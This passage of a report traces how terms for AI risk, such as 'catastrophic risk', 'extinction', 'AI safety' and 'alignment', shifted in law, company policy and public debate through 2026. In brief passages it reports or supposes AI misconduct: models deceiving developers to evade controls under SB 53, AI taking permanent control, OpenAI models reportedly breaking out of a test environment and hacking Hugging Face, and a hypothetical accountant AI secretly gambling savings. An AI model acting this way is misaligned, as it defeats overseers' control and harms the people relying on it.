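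The legislators also created a category for warning signs, the "critical safety incident". It includes cases where loss of control over a model kills or injures even one person. It also includes cases where a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, even if nobody is hurt. The deception must show a materially higher catastrophic risk and occur outside a test designed to provoke it. California gives developers 15 days to report such incidents and New York gives them 72 hours, and both require much faster disclosure when lives are in immediate danger. With this category, the legislators could have kept a high bar for "catastrophic" and still heard about the early signs.

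A better reason for the low threshold is that it is easier to apply. Nobody can say with much confidence whether a terrorist with an AI-designed virus would kill 10,000 people or 10 million. If the threshold were 10 million deaths, a company could accept that its model would help the terrorist and still argue that the attack would probably kill fewer. It would be much harder to argue that a successful attack would hurt fewer than 50 people.

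The low threshold has mostly extended "catastrophic risk" to smaller harms, not to the other kinds of harm that "AI safety" came to include. A driverless car that crashed into a crowd and killed 60 people would probably not count under SB 53, because an accidental crash involves no weapon, cyberattack, murder or escape from human control. Hiring software that rejected a million women would not count either, nor would a rude chatbot.

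SB 53 also covers loss of control, the danger that people worried about extinction care about most. The legislators listed it in their findings next to hacking and biological attacks, and made it one of the three routes to catastrophe. An engineer who has to assess whether a model could evade its developer's control is studying part of the extinction problem, even if the law doesn't call it that.

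Still, the change meets this report's definition of dilution for at least some readers. A compliance officer in California who reads "catastrophic risk" should now think of SB 53's thresholds of 50 people and a billion dollars. Wharton explains the term as the possibility of "mass harm or serious economic damage", which is much closer to SB 53's definition than to the 2008 book's. A researcher who studies nuclear winter may still understand the term in its older sense.

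### Disasters that the legal definition leaves out

An existential catastrophe would normally count as a more severe kind of catastrophe, but some wouldn't count as catastrophic under California's SB 53, because the law has conditions about how the harm happens as well as how large it is.

Under SB 53, the harm has to come from a single incident, so the slow, accumulating kind of existential risk that Kasirzadeh described would be hard to fit into the law. Anthropic made a similar choice in 2023, when it described "broader societal processes where AI may play an indirect role" as important but outside the scope of its policy.

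SB 53 also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government. If the armed forces lawfully used an AI system that started a world war, the resulting deaths might fall outside the definition, however many there were.

AI systems could also take permanent control without killing or seriously injuring anybody. People could lose the power to decide their future while their houses and savings remained intact. The model would have evaded human control, but whether this counted as a catastrophic risk would depend on whether losing control of the world's property counts as losing the property. Under Bostrom's definition, it could easily be an existential catastrophe.

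SB 53's "catastrophic risk" includes smaller harms than "existential risk" does but covers fewer causes, so the two terms are not interchangeable.

### Anthropic drops its number

Anthropic dropped the numbers from its definition of "catastrophic risk" while the two states were lowering theirs. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), from April, says the company uses the term "in its plain meaning", generally for the most severe potential harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and does not adopt any statutory definition. The footnote names SB 53 and says the company will address such laws in separate documents. The same footnote appears in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

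As a result, a company can use "catastrophic risk" in its voluntary policy to mean something like the collapse of global systems, while in a document written to comply with SB 53 the term has to include an incident that seriously injures 51 people.

The company may have a legal reason for keeping them apart. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish under it. A company that used the statutory phrase loosely in a voluntary policy might worry that a prosecutor would apply the statutory definition.

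The general definition has no number, but the policy's section on AI that could help a well-resourced team develop new chemical or biological weapons uses COVID-19 as a point of comparison. In April 2026, the section covered weapons that could do damage "far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19. By July, it covered weapons with consequences "comparable to or worse than" COVID-19. Anthropic (2026) reports in its public change log that it revised this threshold in May to track the threat better.

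Anthropic therefore lowered that threshold too, but from a very high level. COVID-19 killed millions of people, close to the toll of the flu pandemic that the Future of Humanity Institute used as its example in 2008. In three years the company's figure had gone from thousands of deaths to near the term's original scale.

The newer wording is closer to what people worried about extinction want to discuss, but it is harder to check. An outsider could argue that a danger qualified under the 2023 wording by comparing its examples with a forecast of deaths. Under the 2026 footnote, the outsider would first have to persuade the company that a disruption was "fundamental".

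### A prediction from 2023

In the 2023 forum discussion of Krueger's preferred vocabulary, one commenter thought "catastrophic risk" could easily be watered down until people used it for events that killed dozens, rather than millions or billions. They argued that a name for these dangers could reliably keep its meaning in the mainstream only if the ideas behind it became mainstream too. Until then, they expected the name either to be watered down or to stay obscure.

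The commenter's figure of four dozen was almost exactly right. About two years later, California set the threshold at more than 50 people, and New York adopted the same figure the following spring. If anything, the prediction was too cautious, because both laws also count injuries and purely financial losses.

The prediction was less accurate about how far the change would spread. Two state laws fit it so far, but Anthropic's policy has moved the other way and now uses "catastrophic risk" for far larger disasters than it did at first. The federal Act of 2022 still reserves "global catastrophic risk" for harm to civilisation worldwide.

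The commenter thought "existential risk" was a safer choice, but also vulnerable. American law has so far supported that view, since the 2022 Act ties the term to human extinction, but journalists also use it when writing about struggling carmakers.

SB 53's drafters defined "catastrophic risk" precisely, which was supposed to keep the term from being watered down, and then deliberately changed the threshold from 100 to 50. A number makes a term's current meaning clear, but it is also very easy to change. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not "catastrophic risk", so the figure of 50 will probably stay until legislators decide to change it again.

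## Saying "extinction" outright

Someone who wants to warn about extinction can say that AI might kill everyone, without using a special term. A legislature could amend a special term's definition, or people could drop an adjective such as "existential" from it.

People worried about AI have warned of extinction outright in a public statement, a book title and a series of posts about a resignation.

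### The statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that Hendrycks directs, published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to make reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a priority, alongside other dangers to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks.

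Hendrycks explained most of the choices behind the statement, but apparently not the word "extinction". He told Roose that he kept the statement to 22 words so that experts could sign even if they disagreed about the particular dangers or remedies. He said a menu of 30 proposals would have diluted the message. Vincent reported in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* that Hendrycks told the Australian broadcaster ABC the public "deserves to know what the stakes are". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) gives no reason for the word either.

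The best clue to why the statement says "extinction" is its preamble, which DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes. The preamble says that people can find it hard to voice concerns about AI's most severe risks, and that the statement aims to "overcome this obstacle". Krueger has told Canadian parliamentarians that for most of his time in the field, extinction was "a taboo topic" that researchers thought could damage their careers. A euphemism would not have challenged that taboo. Hendrycks had used "x-risk" in a paper's title only a year earlier, so he probably avoided the shorter term on purpose.

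Even so, one signer, the security expert Bruce Schneier, did not think he had signed a warning about extinction. Later that week, he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that the headlines had surprised him. "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction," he wrote. He had taken the sentence to mean that AI was about as dangerous as pandemics and nuclear war, and so should be taken seriously but without panic.

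His reading is less careless than it sounds, because most pandemics and most nuclear wars would leave many survivors, so the second half of the sentence makes the first half seem milder. The comparison probably made the statement easier to sign, but it also let a careful reader think of a danger other than extinction.

Nobody seems to have measured how many people read the statement, so the evidence of its reach is mainly the news coverage, which Schneier called extensive. The New York Times and the BBC both put "extinction" in their headlines. But Roose's first sentence in the Times called AI an "existential threat", and Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning* described a statement about "existential risks", though the statement doesn't use the word "existential". Few readers would have noticed the difference, since most take both words to mean that everyone dies.

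### The book of 2025

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where "it" means artificial superintelligence. The title doesn't compare AI to pandemics or use a softening word like "risk", so nobody could endorse it and later claim to have meant a smaller disaster, such as a flu outbreak.

The drawback is that fewer people can agree with it. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could sign the 2023 statement but would have to reject the book's title. Someone who expects AI to take over but leave some people alive would also have to reject it, and critics had already objected to "AI notkilleveryoneism" on the same grounds. The book's claim is a little narrower than its title, since it concerns superintelligence built with methods and understanding like today's.

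The book reached the New York Times bestseller list, so it sold well compared with other books at the time, though this doesn't show how many people read it. A title like this also reaches people who only see it in a shop window or a review.

Soares has made the same case to live audiences, including one at Harvard. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of that audience before and after the event. One question asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The survey did not ask about extinction separately, although Soares is known for saying "everyone dies", so someone could give a high number while expecting most people to live. The researchers adapted the question from an earlier survey of AI experts and kept the wording close, which makes the answers easier to compare.

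### The resignation of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026. He explained why in seven posts on X, accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reproduces another post, in which he said the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

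He also complained that many executives and senior researchers among his colleagues "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while admitting in private that they are afraid. Critch had made much the same complaint about "AI safety" six years earlier.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied more bluntly that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

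Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". The words in brackets restore the broader half of Critch's definition of existential safety. Marks evidently felt that "extinction" alone left something out, even in an argument about plain speaking.

The reported view count for Coxon's announcement rose from 86 million on the morning of 9 September (Harding, *Anthropic Researcher Claims AI Could ‘Kill Us All,’ Publicly Quits*) to over 115 million later that day (Axios, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). It was above 150 million on the afternoon of 10 September (Forlini, Fortune, 2026) and 169 million on 13 September (paddo, *I Agree With Jacob*, personal blog, 2026).

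These figures are views, and X can count one person several times, so they can't show that the posts reached more than 100 million *people* overnight, as PBS reported. The audience was still clearly enormous for the subject. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) compared it with two earlier resignation posts.

| Who resigned | Wording | Views |
| --- | --- | --- |
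| Jan Leike, from OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, from Anthropic, February 2026 | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon, from Anthropic, September 2026 | "Gambling with our lives" | 169 million by 13 September |

Coxon's first post, which got the 169 million views, contains neither "extinction" nor "kill". His line about killing everyone came in his third post. The 2023 statement also said "extinction" and had far more famous signatories, but it drew a much smaller reaction. The table therefore doesn't show that Leike lost his audience by saying "safety" or that Coxon found one by talking about death.

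The blogger paddo thinks the posts spread because of the replies. Researchers had been resigning with similar warnings for two years, and their former employers had mostly kept quiet. This time, senior people who still worked there publicly agreed with the warning.

Lichtenberg gives more weight to timing. From about February and March 2026, polls had found that most Americans opposed new data centres, so Coxon was writing for people who already distrusted the industry. Lichtenberg also mentions Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's theory of the "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and repeat it, so others hear it more often too. This can happen to true claims as easily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he is right.

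Coxon also had help from The Wall Street Journal, which quoted him in an exclusive published 18 minutes before his posts appeared, and from three AI policy accounts that shared the posts within 15 minutes. This resignation differed from the earlier ones in so many ways that nobody can tell how much the wording contributed.

The wording affected how people heard Hubinger's estimate. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* points out that inside an AI company, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for great uncertainty about a new technology, but to outsiders it sounds like Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft will end in catastrophe. Researchers had been giving such figures for years, often as "p(doom)", a half-joking term for the probability of disaster that outsiders could ignore as jargon much more easily than "kill all humans".

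People who agreed on the sentence could still disagree on what to do. Coxon had written that a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities might be necessary. On 13 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", but in an essay published the day before, he had written that pacing AI development "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

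### A training camp called "Plz Don't Kill Us"

In July 2026, two months before Coxon resigned, nearly 60 people who make online videos moved into a converted hotel in Berkeley for a month-long camp called Plz Don't Kill Us. The blogger Aella and Ronny Fernandez, who works at the venue, came up with the idea, and MIRI paid part of the cost. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* reports that everyone lived there rent-free but had to post a video of at least 15 seconds every day, and that anyone who missed the midnight deadline had to leave.

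The name expresses the same idea as "AI notkilleveryoneism", but a teenager on TikTok could understand it. Yudkowsky, who had promoted the longer term, visited the camp. This is only one example, and the organisers chose the name partly because it was silly. Still, people close to Yudkowsky chose a blunt phrase over the coined term when they wanted to reach the public.

The camp is a weaker test of whether blunt *videos* work, because the organisers insisted that nobody had to mention AI. They hoped that people who built an audience with other material might talk about the danger later. One participant, Avalon Warren, who had more than 1.3 million followers for videos about hair, make-up and fashion, posted about an incident in which OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

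But the most successful AI video that Transformer reports on corrected false claims about how much water data centres use, and had over 6 million views. The most viewed video in the camp's own feed was about a woman whose best friend hugs her until she admits to texting her ex-boyfriend. Most participants didn't go viral.

At a protest in San Francisco that month, Transformer's reporter saw posters from the camp, one of which read "EVEN THE CEOs WILL DIE". An opera singer who took part in the camp felt "the ick so much" at the protest, and said her friends felt it too when AI came up. CJ the X, a video essayist who advised the participants, suspected the camp could reach only people who already agreed with its founders, because it made no moral argument, for example that billionaires are evil or that AI weakens traditional family values. The reporter thought most people angry about AI resent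 Silicon Valley for forcing its way into their lives and are not thinking about extinction.

### What the experiments compared

An experiment could measure how each term affects readers, which view counts can't. A researcher would randomly show people versions of one paragraph about AI that say "extinction", "existential risk", "catastrophic risk" or "AI safety", then ask what danger the paragraph was about and how much it worried them. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

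The closest evidence comes from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that tested names effective altruists might use for their work. People liked "global catastrophic risk reduction" fairly well, and generally preferred specific causes such as AI safety to broad ideas such as effective altruism. In separate tests of how to describe risk, "global catastrophic risk" did noticeably better than "existential risk". These tests measured which terms people like, and a person might like "AI safety" because it makes them think of reliable cars, which would make it a bad choice for warning them about extinction.

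Other researchers have compared whole messages. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about existential risk have not produced lasting public action because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't connect extinction with their own lives. They say concern rises when the message is about job loss, damaged relationships or mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people to check this.

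Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) recommends a similar order. Its suggested message begins with jobs, data centres and harm to children, then covers the Hugging Face incident, and then future dangers, the last of which is AI threatening humans by itself.

Both can help a campaigner decide what to talk about first. They are little help in choosing vocabulary, because a message about unemployment and a message about extinction describe different dangers. Both also came before Coxon's posts, and people who have since heard an Anthropic researcher say that AI could kill all humans may respond differently.

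Opinion polls don't answer the question either. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* reports a poll that asked American adults whether they agreed with the 2023 sentence, and the Harvard survey used the same sentence. Both measured attitudes, but because everyone read the same words, they can't show whether different wording would have changed the answers. Disagreement is also hard to interpret, because a person might think AI is very dangerous and still rank it below nuclear war.

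### "Fear marketing"

Some critics suspect that AI companies talk about extinction because it makes their products sound powerful. Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan raised a related worry in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply to the Center for AI Safety's statement. They argued that the industry leaders who signed the statement had proposed regulations that would strengthen their own position. They warned against people who want to profit from bringing fire and also "be trusted as the firefighters".

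The suspicion came back in 2026. Axios reports that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a terrible mistake by Anthropic or calculated "fear marketing", a few weeks before a share sale that could value the company at $2 trillion.

Coxon had expected this and wrote in his posts that the warning was "not a marketing stunt". He told Axios that he had left two months before any of his shares vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's value. That is a good answer for Coxon, but it doesn't apply to the people who stayed. For Hubinger, the better reply is that he told the public, including investors, that the company wasn't clearly on track to solve its most important problem. The signers in 2023 also included philosophers, climate scientists and pandemic experts, who had no AI models to sell.

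A company may still profit from warning about extinction, but that wouldn't make the warning insincere or false.

### Attention to present harms

The most common criticism in 2023 was that talking about extinction distracts people from what AI is already doing. Fortune (2023) criticized the statement for drawing attention away from propaganda and bias, and pointed out that a danger can affect all of society without being existential. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan asked why anyone should focus on extinction in particular when a pandemic was still under way and climate change had very likely begun to be catastrophic.

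Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in three experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, as a source of harm today or as a benefit. Reading about catastrophe made people more concerned about it, but no less concerned about present harms, which already worried them more.

This is good evidence against the idea that individuals have a fixed amount of worry. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the result leaves open what happens to institutions. A regulator can't send the same ten inspectors to two places at once, and a foundation can't spend the same money on research into superintelligence and on work against discrimination in hiring.

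*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms by driving investment and hype. To support this claim, critics would have to show more than a correlation between the talk and the investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT increased both the investment and the fear. Even if warnings about extinction did bring in money, critics would still have to show that the money made it harder to deal with present harms.

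### Alarm without instructions

Forlini complained that Coxon left the public "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next". Coxon's suggestion of a temporary ban at least partly answers this, but it was in his sixth post, which many people who saw the first probably never reached. Remedies were left out of the 2023 statement to get more signatures.

It is hard to say whether blunt wording causes panic. Nobody seems to have measured the "online panic" that Axios wrote of, and view counts don't show whether readers were frightened or amused. If Trippenbach and colleagues are right that people avoid thinking about death, many may ignore a warning about extinction.

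The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport was angry rather than frightened. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, a post about Hubinger and Marks, he argued that "AI could kill all humans" is too vague about what "AI" means. He thinks the real danger is a narrow type of system, an agent that has hacking tools and few safety checks and runs for days unsupervised. He wrote that companies could stop building such agents and lose almost no revenue.

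This is a fair point about the wording, since most people who hear "AI" think of the chatbot on their phone. But Hubinger's post also mentioned superintelligence, so he was probably thinking of systems much more capable than the agents Newport describes. Newport doubts that such agents could become superintelligent on their own, and clearer wording would not settle that disagreement about the future of the technology.

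Newport's title turned Hubinger's warning into a threat, which also shows that a plain sentence can be distorted even when its words keep their meaning. Below the post, one reader wrote that they felt appalled but powerless, and another asked, "can't we just unplug it?"

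## Why the names keep drifting

The meaning of a label such as "AI safety" can change while its wording stays the same, whereas Cal Newport had to reword Hubinger's warning to turn it into a threat.

The drift has four main explanations. Newcomers with other aims may take over a respected name. A name may have to lose precision to become popular. The community may have defined its words badly. Or political opponents may discredit a name until institutions stop using it. All four could be partly true, but they imply different things about what will happen to the next name.

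### Newcomers with other aims

Suppose a foundation starts offering grants for "AI safety". A team that makes warehouse robots more reliable can honestly apply, and if it gets the money, its next paper will probably have "AI safety" in the title. After a few hundred grants like this, most people who look up the phrase will find papers about robot reliability.

In *OpenAI’s Alignment Plan is not S.M.A.R.T*, a forum post about the company's alignment research, Søren Elverlin objected to how much OpenAI included under "alignment". If InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, failed to follow a simple one, Elverlin considered that a lack of ability, and didn't count persistently biased answers as misalignment either. Elverlin argued that the goal of alignment was that AI should not kill everyone, and that "this focus should not be diluted".

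Elverlin worried that OpenAI might extend "alignment" to cover things at which it already had an advantage, and called this "Alignment-washing", after greenwashing. The worry was modeled on "Embrace, Extend, Extinguish", a strategy in which a company adopts a shared standard, adds its own features and then drives out the competition. Microsoft, a major partner of OpenAI, has a reputation for using it. Elverlin admitted that the charge was very speculative, and a commenter replied that the same evidence would fit a company that was sincerely trying to solve the problem and had published an unfinished plan.

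Some safety engineers make a similar complaint about the AI safety community itself. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that the meanings of "safety" in AI may directly contradict the one systems engineers use. In its view, alignment makes a system meet its designers' intentions, which is different from making it safe. For example, an autopilot could do exactly what its designers asked and still fly into a mountain because they hadn't told it to avoid mountains.

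Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, accuse AI companies and "AI safety" organisations of "safety revisionism". They say these groups have replaced established safety methods and terms with ill-defined ones, which speeds up the military use of AI while lowering standards. On this account, the people worried about extinction were the newcomers, which weakens their claim to the word "safety". Capture could still explain why the word's meaning changed again after they adopted it.

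If capture is the main cause, a new name will keep its meaning until using it brings money, jobs or prestige. Its meaning will then widen to include whatever the newcomers were already doing. "AI notkilleveryoneism" has brought its users very little money, work or prestige and has mostly kept its meaning, as this explanation predicts. Capture gives no reason to expect an old meaning to return unless the newcomers move on to another name.

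### The price of becoming popular

The forum commenter who correctly predicted how much the threshold for "catastrophic risk" would drop had a more hopeful explanation. They expected a mainstream name to be diluted only until the ideas behind it became mainstream too.

A term's meaning could drift without anyone redefining it, because people fit an unfamiliar term to ideas they already have. In 2016, someone who had never considered that AI might cause extinction would probably have thought of crash tests on hearing "AI safety". After a month of headlines about AI killing everyone, the same person might think of extinction instead.

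A word can also become popular because solving the problem it names is useful. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* describes what happened after GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT. GPT-3 only predicted text, so people who wanted a translation had to trick it into giving one. They could type "Strawberry -> Fraise", then "Orange -> Orange", then "Apple ->", and it would continue with "Pomme". Alignment techniques trained the model to act as if it wanted to follow instructions, which made it a product anyone could use.

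Krueger writes that problems most AI researchers had dismissed as nonsense became central to their work almost overnight. They began to use "alignment" for getting language models to do what people want. The original problem was getting a model to *want* to do it. A model that gives a wrong translation because it doesn't know French is misaligned in the newer sense but not in the older one. Thousands of engineers could miss that difference without intending to change the word's meaning.

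If popularity is the main cause, a new name will lose its meaning as it spreads and regain it if the idea becomes familiar. The names that never lose their meaning will mostly be those few people use. "AI notkilleveryoneism" is consistent with both popularity and capture, so it isn't evidence for one over the other. A name that recovered its meaning would be better evidence for popularity.

### Was "alignment" ever a narrow word?

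In January 2023, Paul Christiano replied to Elverlin's post that "alignment" had never meant only "AI doesn't kill everyone". He had seen many people complain that companies had corrupted the word, and he answered with a short history of it:

- Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, spoke of "value alignment", by which he meant roughly matching what an AI system tries to achieve to the values of the human race.
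- As far as Christiano knew, MIRI first used the term in a paper that defined "aligned" as "reliably pursues beneficial goals".
- Christiano himself used to say "AI control". He switched to "AI alignment" in 2017 at the suggestion of Rob Bensinger and MIRI, who proposed it as a synonym for Bostrom's "control problem", the difficulty of getting an AI system to serve the interests of the people who built it. Christiano uses it for building AI systems that try to do what their operators want.
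- Yudkowsky used it for all the research relevant to building sufficiently advanced AI that produces good outcomes when someone runs it.

Each of these is broader than avoiding extinction. For example, an AI accountant might learn to chase trading bonuses and quietly gamble away its client's savings. Even if nobody died, it would be misaligned by Christiano's definition because it wasn't trying to do what the client wanted.

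Christiano called Yudkowsky's definition "absolutely terrible". Under that definition, a project counts as alignment only if it actually helps produce good outcomes, and researchers disagree about which projects do. Someone studying the inner workings of language models and someone trying to improve international treaties could each say that only their own work was alignment. Christiano thought people should define the problem they want to work on and argue separately that it matters. He blamed the confusion on "a community being bad at defining and using terms".

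In another forum discussion that year, he accepted that one of Yudkowsky's pages was evidence of very broad early usage. But he still denied that the word had clearly had a broad meaning, unless that just meant that people had used it too vaguely to agree on a meaning.

He also suggested using "AI safety" for reducing any bad effects of AI and "AI existential safety" for reducing the risk of existential catastrophe. He had some sympathy for "AI notkilleveryoneism" as a name for one part of existential safety, stopping an AI system from deliberately killing everyone. But he usually described that goal in a longer phrase, and kept short words such as "alignment", "robustness" and "interpretability" for technical problems he thought were relevant to it. He called "AI notkilleveryoneism" a recent proposal, so the word was already in circulation a month before Mowshowitz's first newsletter.

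On reflection, Elverlin no longer believed that "AI alignment" had ever referred only to existential risk, but said that LessWrong discussions of it had usually been mainly about that. When Bostrom wrote about an AI system harming a project's interests, he was discussing existential risk, not things like gender bias. Elverlin now claimed only that some of what OpenAI called alignment was really something else, such as getting GPT to understand and follow instructions better.

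Christiano divided that example in two. Teaching GPT to understand instructions improves its capability, but training it to follow instructions it already understands is alignment. He agreed that Bostrom's control problem was about superintelligence. But if "alignment" is restricted in the same way, either nobody is doing alignment research yet, or people have to argue about which work on today's models will turn out to be relevant.

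Christiano's account is persuasive for "alignment" but fits "AI safety" less neatly, because Critch says people did use "AI safety" as a euphemism for preventing extinction. Still, using a euphemism means writing one thing and meaning another, which is close to the fault Christiano describes.

The older terms give only limited support for the idea that bad definitions are the main cause of drift, and that a new name would keep its meaning if its users defined it precisely and kept to the definition. Bostrom defined "existential risk" carefully, and specialists still use his wording, but most lay readers haven't read his definition and think the term just means extinction.

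### When a name becomes a political liability

On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025), says the new name reflects the institute's focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would have a new team on criminal misuse and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

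Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and Ian Hogarth, its chair, said its focus had been on security from the start. Kraus (2025) disagrees in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, pointing out that the institute had pledged in 2023 to study bias and misinformation. Kyle was right about the work on the most dangerous capabilities, which did continue.

Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that other programmes in his department were dealing with bias. He said the new name matched "public expectations of an organisation like the Institute". He also warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. The press release had given only examples of misuse, so someone who read only that might have thought the institute no longer cared about losing control of AI.

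Critics thought the institute's purpose had changed along with its name. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, saw the renamed institute's partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory as a turn towards military and national security uses of AI. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) also treats the renaming as a real change of purpose. It cites an international standard, ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk and leaves society to judge what is tolerable. Security, by contrast, protects a boundary set by an owner, so a bank vault can be perfectly secure even if a clerk locked inside would suffocate.

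For people worried about extinction, the change had mixed results. The institute dropped "safety" from its name, but it also stopped covering bias, one of the subjects that had made the word ambiguous. In October 2026, the AI Security Institute still described its goal on its website as advanced AI that is "safe, secure and beneficial".

Kraus reports that some Republicans regard "AI safety" as a polite name for progressive social causes, though neither the press release nor the letter mentions American politics. At a summit in Paris days before Kyle's announcement, Vice President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety". That April, Senator Ted Cruz accused a nonprofit of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" in line with what he called Biden-era censorship about race and gender. The United States later renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.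 The G7's statement on AI that summer didn't contain the word "safety".

Kraus attributes only part of this to the Trump administration. France joined Germany and Italy in opposing some European rules on AI in late 2023, a year before Trump's re-election, and Kraus thinks lobbying by technology companies has probably played a part too. So American pressure may have influenced Britain's choice of name, but the timing alone can't prove it.

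In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, Krueger complains that opponents tied "AI safety" to "wokeness", which fits this account. He thinks they did this to dismiss concerns about unemployment and killer robots as well as extinction, though he isn't sure how well it worked. He adds that later studies found models were biased against conservatives, which made even bias a concern for both parties.

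If political pressure is the main cause, a new name could keep its meaning and still disappear from official documents once one party associated it with the other. A narrow name would offer some protection, because it would be hard to present "AI existential safety" as a programme about race and gender, though an opponent could still call it alarmist. "AI security" is probably safer for now, since few politicians want to oppose security.

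### The case for keeping the broad meaning

The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue for the broad meaning of "AI safety" in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), whereas people who complain about drift usually assume that the narrow meaning was better. They propose a definition called the Safety Conception, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI.

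They think many researchers would accept this definition if asked, but wouldn't follow it in practice. For example, the Wikipedia article they cite defines AI safety as preventing accidents, misuse and other harms, then adds that the field is particularly concerned with existential risks.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare their definition with two narrower ones. The Catastrophic Conception defines AI safety as mainly or entirely about preventing catastrophic harm from future systems. The Engineering Conception treats it as a branch of safety engineering, so a project counts as AI safety only if it uses engineering methods. The definitions classify four projects as follows.

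| Project | Safety Conception | Catastrophic Conception | Engineering Conception |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removing racial bias from hiring software | Yes | No | Yes, if it uses engineering methods |
| Arguing from theory that very capable AI would seek power | Yes | Yes | No |
| Designing a licensing system for companies that train the largest models | Yes | Yes, if the aim is to prevent a catastrophe | No |
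| Explaining a refused loan only because the applicant has a right to know | No | No | No |

As the last row shows, even the Safety Conception leaves out work that aims at justice or openness for its own sake, and work on using AI to make life better.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini then ask which concept of AI safety would be best, whatever people have meant by the phrase so far. They want a concept that explains why typical AI safety projects belong to one field and helps reduce the harm AI does.

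On the first point, they note that most technical work in the field consists of experiments on existing models and has no special connection with extinction. A chatbot can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it learned from, so a definition limited to catastrophes would separate two problems with a single cause. Many of the feared catastrophes are also larger versions of harms that other researchers already study, such as damage to democracy.

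On the second point, they imagine three research communities, each organised around one of the definitions. The community that follows the Safety Conception ranks projects by how much harm they are expected to prevent, and governments consult whoever knows most about preventing harm. The community that cares only about catastrophes automatically gives present harms a low priority and leaves out experts on those harms.

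If AI safety means preventing catastrophes from future systems, experiments on today's models count as safety work only if we assume their lessons will apply to those systems. Two teams could run almost the same experiments, and only the team willing to talk about future systems would count as doing AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini call this gatekeeping. They also fear that companies could talk about distant catastrophes while resisting effective regulation.

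One worry is that extinction would get less attention under the broad definition. Some defenders of that definition answer that extinction would lose only its automatic priority, since the community would still put work on catastrophes first if it prevented the most harm. They suspect that other work prevents more.

They recommend that research on social harms and on catastrophes appear at the same conferences, that AI companies not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that funders consider projects that never mention existential risk. They also say that their argument applies to any attempt to create a separate discipline for existential risk, whatever its name, so calling it "AI existential safety" would not satisfy them.

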